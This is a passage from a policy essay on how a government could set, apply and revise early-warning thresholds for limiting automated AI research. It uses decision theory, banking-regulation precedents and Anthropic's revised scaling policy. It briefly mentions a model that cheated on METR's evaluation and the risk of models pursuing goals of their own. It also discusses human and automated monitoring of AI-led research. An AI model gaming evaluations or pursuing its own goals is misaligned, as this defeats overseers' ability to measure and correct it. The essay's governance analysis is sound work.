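| Cheap, or useful anyway, if the risk proves low | Yes | Probably, since auditors can also check security | No |
| Doesn't put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage | Only if every large company answers the same questions | Only if every large company admits auditors | No, unless foreign companies slow down too |
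| Hard to misuse | Mostly, apart from leaks | Less so, since auditors see more secrets | Depends on who declares it and whether it expires |

Handling reports costs little. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year on dangerous AI abilities for $8 million, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They wanted the office to start as a simple "fire alarm" and move to continuous monitoring if the evidence of danger grew, which is a sensible way to build a capacity that the government may not need.

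Some of the information would be useful even if AI never sped up its own development. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) suggested asking companies how much of their research budget goes on computing and how much on staff. A shift in spending toward computing at AI companies could be an early sign of automation in other kinds of research too. IFP's list includes how often people review AI's work. It also includes how far the models a company uses internally are ahead of those it sells, which a government could use to judge how out of date public benchmarks are.

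The fourth criterion is that a trigger should not penalise careful companies. A company that looks hard for signs of automation will find more of them than one that barely looks, so the government should specify the tests or have its auditors run them, rather than rely on whatever each company happens to find.

### When an early trigger fails

Information has value in this calculation only if it could change a decision. In the running example, an indicator that can at most double the odds could never justify the limit on its own, so it would be worthless for that purpose, however easy it was to collect. It could still help if other evidence might raise the odds the rest of the way.

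Auditors' findings are equally useless for this purpose if the Secretary has no power to act on them. No U.S. law now in force is written to let her limit automated research, so today the findings would be most useful for persuading Congress to pass one. If research accelerates quickly, Congress might not pass it in time. An early trigger is therefore much more useful if lawmakers write the strong trigger at the same time.

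Delay is similarly harmful, as the narrow range for the two-month audit shows. METR has recommended that federal agencies learn how to review companies' safety plans before they urgently need to.

Companies may also hide what the auditors are looking for. Kraprayoon and colleagues say companies might not report a dangerous ability because they want to protect trade secrets or avoid legal liability. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face.

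Suppose that half of the companies undergoing fast acceleration could make it look like ordinary progress. The auditors' hit rate would fall from 84 percent to 50, and the range of prior probabilities in which an audit is worthwhile would shrink to about 4–15 percent. If the probability of fast acceleration was 10 percent before the audit, a clean result would lower it to only 6 percent, compared with 2 percent if all companies were honest. Protecting whistleblowers would help, because hiding a large research programme requires many people to keep quiet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would strengthen these protections.

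A trigger that fires often can make people careless. Hospital monitors sound so many unnecessary alarms that staff sometimes miss a real one, and auditors who keep finding nothing may search less carefully. The government can reduce this risk by making early responses routine, such as a quarterly report, which doesn't feel like an alarm. Nobody outside CAISI needs to hear that a lower threshold has been crossed. Any announcement should again include the probability. When forecasters warned of drought in southern Africa around the 1998 El Niño, many farmers took the forecast as a certainty and planted less, and the public was angry when the drought didn't come.

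The last danger is that each step makes the next one politically hard to avoid. Once the Secretary has sent auditors into a company, she may find it hard to explain why she isn't doing more, especially if the visit becomes public. Companies that expect this will resist the auditors as fiercely as they would resist the limit and will have more reason to hide things from them, so the early response would no longer be a low-burden step.

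The Red Cross deliberately makes its responses automatic because its usual mistake was hesitating. That works when acting in vain costs a few francs per person. When a response costs $50 billion, the Secretary should make a new finding each time, based on the current probability and not on the fact that auditors are already there. IFP's thresholds allow for this because they only prompt the government to consider acting. It would be reasonable to make reports and audits automatic but leave the limit to the Secretary, who must decide by a deadline and explain her decision in writing.

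### Standing down

A government also needs rules for ending a response. If it used the same threshold for starting and stopping, the limit would switch on and off whenever the probability wavered around 10 percent. Engineers avoid this in thermostats by using two thresholds, such as turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Such a gap can also make sense because starting the limit causes losses that continuing it does not. Suppose that 0.3 of the limit's 1 unit of loss comes from starting it, as companies abandon experiments and inspectors move in, and 0.7 comes from keeping it going for six months. If the limit would prevent a loss of 10 units, as before, continuing it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.7 / 10, or 7 percent. The Secretary would therefore impose the limit at 10 percent but lift it only below 7 percent. On the original indicator, those thresholds correspond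 to scores of 1.40 and 1.14.

This argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If foreign rivals were catching up, a second six months of the limit might do 1.5 units of harm instead of 0.7, and continuing would be worthwhile only above 15 percent. The Secretary would then need more evidence to renew the limit than to impose it. A lower threshold for standing down is therefore safest in the case of auditors, who cost about the same each period and take weeks to become useful again if they leave. Before renewing the limit, she should make a new estimate of the harm another six months would do.

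The gap should apply when the danger seems to have receded, but not when the original evidence turns out to be wrong. If the Secretary imposed the limit because of a time horizon that METR later corrected, she should recalculate the probability without the error and lift the limit at once if the probability falls below 10 percent. On Guadeloupe, the evacuation continued for months after a laboratory cast doubt on the report of fresh glass, although the volcano was still exploding.

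It also helps to withdraw responses one at a time. If the Secretary lifts the limit but keeps the auditors, she will find out sooner if lifting it was a mistake. She could withdraw the auditors after two consecutive readings below the lower threshold and rely on quarterly reports again. If an audit finds nothing, CAISI may reasonably want to raise the early threshold, but it should first test the new threshold against all its past readings and publish the reason for the change.

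Expiry dates are a useful safeguard, but they don't guarantee that a measure will end. Under the International Health Regulations, temporary recommendations issued during an emergency lapse after three months unless the World Health Organization (WHO) renews them. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and was still renewing it more than ten years later. Polio remained a real danger, so each renewal may have been right, but an emergency that has lasted a decade is no longer a sign that something has changed.

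## Applying a stated risk tolerance and holding to it

The thresholds for starting and ending the limit all rest on the assumption that the avoidable loss from a missed warning is nine times the loss from a false alarm. Evidence can narrow the range of plausible values for that ratio, but someone still has to decide how much to give up to guard against a disaster that may never come. A government can state that decision in several ways, some of which commit it to more than its officials may realise.

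### Ratios, caps and regret

The simplest way to state a risk tolerance is as a loss ratio, which gives the break-even probability directly. But politicians then have to say how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm, and few would want to do that in public. The ratio also doesn't show how often the trigger will fail. At a ratio of 9, the trigger in the running example misses 46 percent of real events. A minister who finds that unacceptable either has a higher ratio in mind or needs a better indicator.

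She might prefer to cap missed warnings, for instance by requiring the trigger to catch at least 90 percent of real events. Voters would understand that promise, but analysts can check it only if they know how the indicator behaves during fast acceleration, which nobody has seen. The cap also doesn't limit false alarms, so with a poor enough indicator, the trigger could meet it only by staying on nearly all the time.

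Another option is to cap false alarms. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any such cap, the trigger with the highest hit rate is one that fires whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value. Scientists follow the Neyman–Pearson approach when they accept a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect that isn't there. Analysts can use quiet periods, of which there are at least a few, to check whether a trigger stays within the cap. But a government could stay within the cap and still miss most real events, because the cap doesn't account for how bad a miss would be.

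Some officials may refuse to put any probability on fast acceleration. They could use minimax regret, a rule from the 1950s. Regret is the difference between the loss they suffer and the smallest loss they could have had if they had known the truth. They choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Without an indicator, a needless limit brings a regret of 1 and a missed warning a regret of 9, so they would always impose the limit. With the indicator, they would pick the threshold at which the two regrets are equal:

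9 × miss rate = 1 × false alarm rate

This happens at a score of −0.07, where the trigger fires in 53 percent of quiet periods. Someone who put the probability of fast acceleration at 27 percent would choose the same threshold, so the officials have still, in effect, assumed a probability.

The rule works better if they give at least a range for the probability. Suppose they put it between 2 and 10 percent and measure regret against the best threshold for the true probability. The threshold is then 1.19, and if the true probability is in that range, they lose at most 0.04 units per period by not knowing it.

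### The loss ratio behind each cap

The best trigger under either cap also compares the likelihood ratio with a fixed value. We can therefore work backwards to the loss ratio that would have led to the same threshold:

implied loss ratio = odds against the event ÷ likelihood ratio at the threshold

In the running example, the odds against fast acceleration are 24 to 1. A threshold that misses only 10 percent of real events has to be 1.28 standard deviations below their average score of 1.5, which is 0.22. About 41 percent of quiet periods score higher than that. The likelihood ratio at 0.22 is 0.45, so officials who adopt this 10 percent cap on misses are implicitly treating a missed warning as about 53 times as bad as a false alarm (24 / 0.45).

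| Rule | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Implied loss ratio | Loss over 1,000 periods if the true ratio is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio of 9 | 1.40 | 54% | 8% | 9 | 243 |
| Miss at most 10% | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 53 | 433 |
| At most 5% false alarms | 1.64 | 44% | 5% | 6 | 249 |
| Minimax regret, probability unknown | −0.07 | 94% | 53% | 82 | 527 |
| Minimax regret, probability 2–10% | 1.19 | 62% | 12% | 12 | 249 |

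If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cap on misses does more harm than never imposing a limit, which would lose 360 units. Under the cap, companies would spend about 40 percent of the time under needless restrictions. The cap may still be right for people who think a miss is 53 times as bad, but they should state that ratio, because "we will catch nine out of ten" sounds much more moderate.

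If a minister asked for the caps on false alarms and missed warnings to be met at once, no threshold on the present indicator could do it. She would need an indicator whose average score was 2.93 standard deviations higher during fast acceleration than in quiet periods. The difference is 1.5 now and would be 2.5 with auditors in the companies.

The implied ratio also depends on the prior probability of danger. If new evidence raised that probability from 4 percent to 20 percent, a 5 percent cap on false alarms would leave the threshold at 1.64, but the implied ratio would fall from 6 to about 1. The government would then be treating a missed warning as hardly worse than a false alarm, without having decided to. Anyone who sets a cap should therefore recalculate the implied ratio whenever the prior probability changes.

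### How bank regulators state their preference

Economists who study financial crises have written preferences like these into formulas for years. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on data from 18 countries. They were looking for signs of booms in share and property prices that ended in serious slumps, which are related to banking crises but more common. They described the policymaker's loss as

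loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

where θ (theta) is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1. A policymaker who ignores the indicator can always hold the loss to θ by never raising the alarm, or to 1 − θ by always raising it. An indicator's "usefulness" is how far it brings the loss below the smaller of those two.

With equal weights, the best indicator was a measure of how far private credit across the 18 countries had risen above its trend. It signaled in 82 percent of the quarters less than a year and a half before a costly boom, and in 32 percent of the others. The loss was 0.25, compared with 0.5 from ignoring the indicator, so the usefulness was 0.25. No indicator had a usefulness above 0.03 when θ was 0.2, or above 0.07 when it was 0.8, so policymakers who care much more about one kind of error than the other do almost as well by ignoring the data. These figures also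 somewhat overstate how well the indicators would have performed, because Alessi and Detken chose the cut-offs with hindsight.

They thought central bankers probably had a θ below one half. A central bank can soften a crash afterwards with low interest rates and emergency lending. If it ends a boom because of a false alarm, the public will blame it. Even acting on a correct warning may bring criticism, since nobody can see the crash it prevented. An official deciding whether to limit AI research would also worry about being blamed for acting, whether the warning was false or correct, but could not count on repairing the damage from a missed warning.

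The weight θ is easy to misread because it applies to error rates, not individual errors. In the running example, each miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but θ is only 0.27 because quiet periods, when false alarms can occur, are much more common than periods that warrant a warning. An official who wanted to weigh both error rates equally would be treating each miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

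Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, use a version that Sarlin proposed in 2013, in which the weight applies to each error. The running example's weight is then 0.9, which shows the preference more plainly. Alessi and Detken (2014) objected in a reply to Sarlin, *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, that his version is too sensitive to small changes in the weight and hard to use for policy. The running example suggests why, since increasing the weight from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the loss ratio from 9 to 19 and lowers the threshold from 1.40 to 0.91. Stating the ratio itself avoids both problems.

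After the 2007–08 crisis, regulators turned one of these indicators into an international guide. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells authorities how to decide when banks should hold extra capital. They calculate the credit gap, which is private credit as a percentage of national income minus its long-term trend. Banks need no extra capital if the gap is below 2 percentage points, and an extra 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets if it is above 10. Between those thresholds, the requirement rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 points means 1.25 percent.

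The Committee wanted the lower threshold to be low enough that the gap would pass it two or three years before a crisis, since banks get up to a year to raise the capital. It also had to be high enough that banks wouldn't have to build the buffer in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. Britain's gap passed the lower threshold of 2 points in the third quarter of 2004 and reached the upper threshold of 10 two years later, a year before its crisis began.

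The guide would have failed elsewhere. In the year before Germany's crisis of 2007, the credit-to-GDP ratio averaged 11 points below trend, and before Japan's in 2008 it was 6 points below. The Committee attributes both crises to banks' international exposures, which a measure of domestic credit doesn't capture. Under the guide, German banks would also have had to hold extra capital in the late 1990s, when no full crisis followed, though they came under severe strain soon afterwards. The Committee also chose the thresholds to fit crises that had already happened. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) warns that officials calculating the gap as events unfold can't rely on it in the same way.

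AI research automation has no past crises to calibrate against, but a government could still copy the sliding scale. For example, it could let companies expand automated research a little when the probability of fast acceleration is 10 percent and not at all when it is 30 percent. A small error in the probability would then cause only a small error in the response. The government could also copy the practice of publishing the criteria, so that critics can say which one they disagree with.

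### Deriving thresholds from a risk limit

Several proposals for AI start with a limit on risk and work towards a measurable threshold. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that a company should first say how much risk is too much. It might say that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Estimates of such risks are unreliable, so the paper recommends using the limit to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

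Suppose Congress decided that the chance of fast acceleration going unnoticed must stay below 0.5 percent in any six-month period. If the prior is 4 percent, the trigger may miss at most one event in eight, which requires a threshold of 0.35 and a false alarm rate of 36 percent. If the prior rose to 8 percent, the trigger could miss only one event in sixteen, and the threshold would fall to about −0.03. A limit on the risk itself makes the trigger more sensitive as fast acceleration becomes more likely, which a fixed cap on either error rate doesn't. But an error in the prior now makes the threshold wrong too, which is the unreliability that Koessler and her co-authors worry about.

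*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) pairs each measure of danger, called a key risk indicator, with a measure of protection, called a key control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. The developer sets both thresholds so that the remaining risk stays within its stated tolerance. For research automation, the risk indicator might be the share of research that AI leads, and the control indicator the share of that work which people or independent monitoring systems check. This lets companies continue if they improve their safeguards. But it requires knowing how much a given safeguard reduces the risk, and there is very little evidence about that for fast acceleration.

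The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, similarly requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards are worse than they think. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead. Each company proposes its own tiers and margins, so two companies could comply with very different tolerances.

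A safety margin can add many false alarms. As noted earlier, the true average score during fast acceleration might be 1.0 instead of 1.5. To catch 90 percent of real events even in that case, a government would have to lower its threshold from 0.22 to −0.28, which would raise the false alarm rate from 41 to 61 percent. The government should publish the margin as a separate number so that nobody adds a second margin for the same uncertainty.

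### How much risk growth is worth

None of these methods determines the risk tolerance. The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate one from how people value consumption and survival. In the simplest model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

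Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts with a v of 6, roughly what American estimates of the value of life imply. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected loss:

10% > v × 1%

So people should continue while v is below 10. As they grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it reaches 10 and they stop.

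How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. When γ is 1, v goes up by 1 each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, so people run the AI for 40 years. When γ is 2, v equals 7 times consumption (relative to today's) minus 1, and it reaches 10 after only a 57 percent rise. Working through the formula gives these results:

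| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Total chance of extinction | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times today's |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times today's |

All three values of γ are within the range that economists commonly use. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about AI while one accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other refuses anything above one in forty. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be risking lives to gain longer lives rather than more consumption.

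The model is far too simple to use for setting a trigger. Its growth and extinction rates are assumptions, and it treats society as one person who receives all the benefits and bears all the risk. Still, it suggests that better evidence won't settle every argument about thresholds.

### Whose tolerance counts

The companies would bear much of the harm from a false alarm but only a little of the harm from a missed warning. In the middle estimate, a needless limit costs $50 billion, of which about $16 billion falls on the five companies as wasted computing and pay. If fast acceleration were real, the limit would prevent losses of $500 billion. Even if the companies were certain that the acceleration was real, they would gain from the limit only if they expected to suffer more than about 3 percent of those losses themselves. Many of their staff care about everyone else too, and more than 1,300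 signed the July letter. But a tolerance set by the companies would probably be too high even if everyone involved was honest.

Governments have a wider view, but the official who decides has her own interests. The Secretary of Commerce could lose her job over a false alarm, while a missed warning might not become obvious until after she had left. Her government also answers to American voters, but fast acceleration could harm people everywhere.

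The people exposed to the danger have the best claim to set the limit, and there is a precedent for treating them differently from those who profit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the most that is tolerable for workers in dangerous jobs, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Fast acceleration has a 4 percent chance of occurring in each six-month period. If it had a 1 percent chance of killing any given person when it occurred, the risk would be about 8 in 10,000 a year, eight times the British limit for the public.

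The people exposed to the risk don't all agree. A patient with an incurable disease may want AI to advance as fast as possible, while her healthy children would rather wait. Legislatures usually settle such differences, and Koessler and her co-authors also conclude that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set risk limits. It would make sense for Congress to set the loss ratio after public hearings, and for CAISI to supply the probabilities. People in other countries would still have no vote, which is another reason to negotiate common guidelines.

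### What happens as a threshold gets close

A risk tolerance is easy to state while the threshold is far away. As the threshold gets closer, the people bound by it can see exactly what they would lose, and they find reasons to move it, some of which may be good.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented case. The company had described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exceptions grew. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests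 three days late, Anthropic also doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its next threshold for automated research. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, the obligation and the pledge to pause. It kept only a higher threshold for automated research.

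Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since RAND had judged that nobody could yet achieve its highest security level. Anthropic said it would rather admit this before reaching its own higher levels than define them loosely enough to comply.

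Under the break-even rule, both of these are claims about facts. If tests are ambiguous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If competitors carry on, a pause by one company prevents less harm, so B is smaller and the company should require a higher probability before it pauses. Neither claim implies that Anthropic now tolerates more risk. But the company had never put a number on acceptable risk, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimates or its preferences changed, though the timing makes it natural to suspect that its preferences did.

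Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were unhappy with the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy dangerous models, and that a real pause would have sent governments a credible signal that no published report could. They also thought other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reporting that came with it. They add that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

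Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably, mainly because of what Anthropic added. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a list of safety goals and reports on its progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers unreleased models too if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund think these measures help to make up for the lost pledge, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. Anthropic also argued that the pledge had given it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because the admission could have halted its work.

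The honesty and the reports have some value. But the episode shows that a company's promise to stop may not last until it is needed if it has no outside enforcement and no stated level of risk.

Thresholds can also drift without anyone rewriting them. Suppose that over the next two years the companies reorganise all their research around AI, so that a needless six-month limit would cause 3 units of loss instead of 1. If the limit still prevented 10 units of loss, the break-even probability would rise from 10 to 30 percent. The companies would have tripled the threshold by making themselves harder to restrain, even though every step applied the rule correctly.

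The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem in 1977, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government may announce that it won't build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, because it doesn't want anyone to live there. But once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect the houses, and people build because they expect this. Similarly, a company that expects the government to give in has a strong reason to automate quickly. If it believed the limit would come, it would keep enough human researchers and customer business to survive it.

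### Binding rules and discretion

Such problems are an argument for binding the Secretary in advance, and so is the experience of bank regulators, who chose discretion. The Basel Committee tells authorities not to follow the credit gap mechanically. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund (2025) find that European authorities follow neither the guide nor the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. Their decisions depend more on how each country funds its bank supervision and whether it has adopted a standard buffer for ordinary times. Döme and Sigmund calculate that if authorities had applied the guide before 2007, European banks would have had enough extra capital to cover the 240 billion euros that governments later spent supporting them.

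That calculation benefits from hindsight, since the Committee had chosen its thresholds with that crisis in mind. The Committee also had sound reasons for wanting judgement. The credit gap can widen simply because national income has fallen, and demanding more capital then would make a recession worse. A strictly automatic AI trigger would have similar problems. If it were based on METR's time horizon, it would have depended on how METR scored a model that cheated. Companies would also learn to stay just below the legal limit.

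The standard buffer makes regulators less dependent on timely warnings. BIS's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* reports that more and more authorities require some extra capital even when they judge risks to be neither high nor low, so they have a buffer to release in a crisis even if they didn't recognise the danger in time. Permanent auditors in the AI companies would serve a similar purpose, because they would already be in place before anyone raised an alarm.

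The Secretary needs some discretion over the six-month limit, but Congress can require her to show how she used it. If she has to publish her probability along with her decision, anyone can work out the preference behind it. Suppose CAISI puts the probability at 15 percent, and she accepts that figure but declines to impose the limit. She must then believe that the avoidable loss is less than 85 / 15, or about 5.7, times the cost. If Congress has set the ratio at 9, she either has departed from the law or has evidence about the costs that she should disclose.

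It helps to agree on all this early, before the indicator nears the threshold and it becomes clear who stands to lose. IFP points out that people who disagree about pacing AI often disagree about how fast automated research could become, and that concrete thresholds might let them compromise. Someone who thinks fast acceleration is impossible gives up little by accepting a strict response to it, since they expect the trigger to fire rarely.

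### Changing the setting

A government will still need to revise its trigger, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes. The difficulty is correcting them without letting a change in its risk tolerance pass as a correction.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz identify a related mistake in crisis warnings. Analysts commonly recalculate the best threshold each time new data arrive, so the threshold shifts with noise in the data. In simulations and two real datasets, fixing the probability threshold in advance, based on preferences alone, generally gave better predictions on new data. It also means that policy changes only when the danger changes. In the running example, analysts would fix the loss ratio. The break-even probability would change only with the estimated costs, and the indicator threshold would change whenever analysts learned more about the indicator or the prior.

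The following procedure keeps the two kinds of change apart:

1. Before the trigger takes effect, the government publishes the loss ratio, the costs it rests on, the prior, and the indicator's estimated hit rate and false alarm rate.
2. CAISI may revise the probabilities and error rates at any time, if it publishes the evidence. Independent economists review the costs once a year.
3. After each revision, CAISI recalculates the threshold with the old preferences. The new threshold takes effect at once.
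4. Anyone who wants a different threshold from that one is proposing a change of preference. Only Congress can make it, after a public hearing.
5. A change of preference that makes the trigger less sensitive takes effect six months later, and never while an alarm is in force.

Suppose the Secretary proposes to raise the threshold from 1.40 to 1.80, and explains that fast acceleration now looks less likely. CAISI agrees and lowers the prior from 4 percent to 3. With a loss ratio of 9, that raises the threshold to 1.60. Reaching 1.80 would also require lowering the loss ratio from 9 to 6.7. The Secretary can raise the threshold to 1.60 immediately, but she has to ask Congress for the rest of the increase.

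The avoidable loss depends on both facts, such as how many people a catastrophe would kill, and values, such as how much weight to give people who are not yet born. The government should record these separately, so that an official can't reduce the loss ratio by quietly leaving out future generations. It should also tell the annual reviewers to report how much of any increase in the cost of the limit comes from the companies' own decisions to depend on automated research. Congress could then refuse to let that part raise the threshold.

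The six-month delay would be a nuisance if the original preference had been a plain mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, so the law could allow a quick correction if both parties' leaders agreed. For several years after any change, CAISI should also keep calculating whether the old trigger would have fired. If it would have and the new one has not, CAISI should tell Congress that week, while there may still be time to act.
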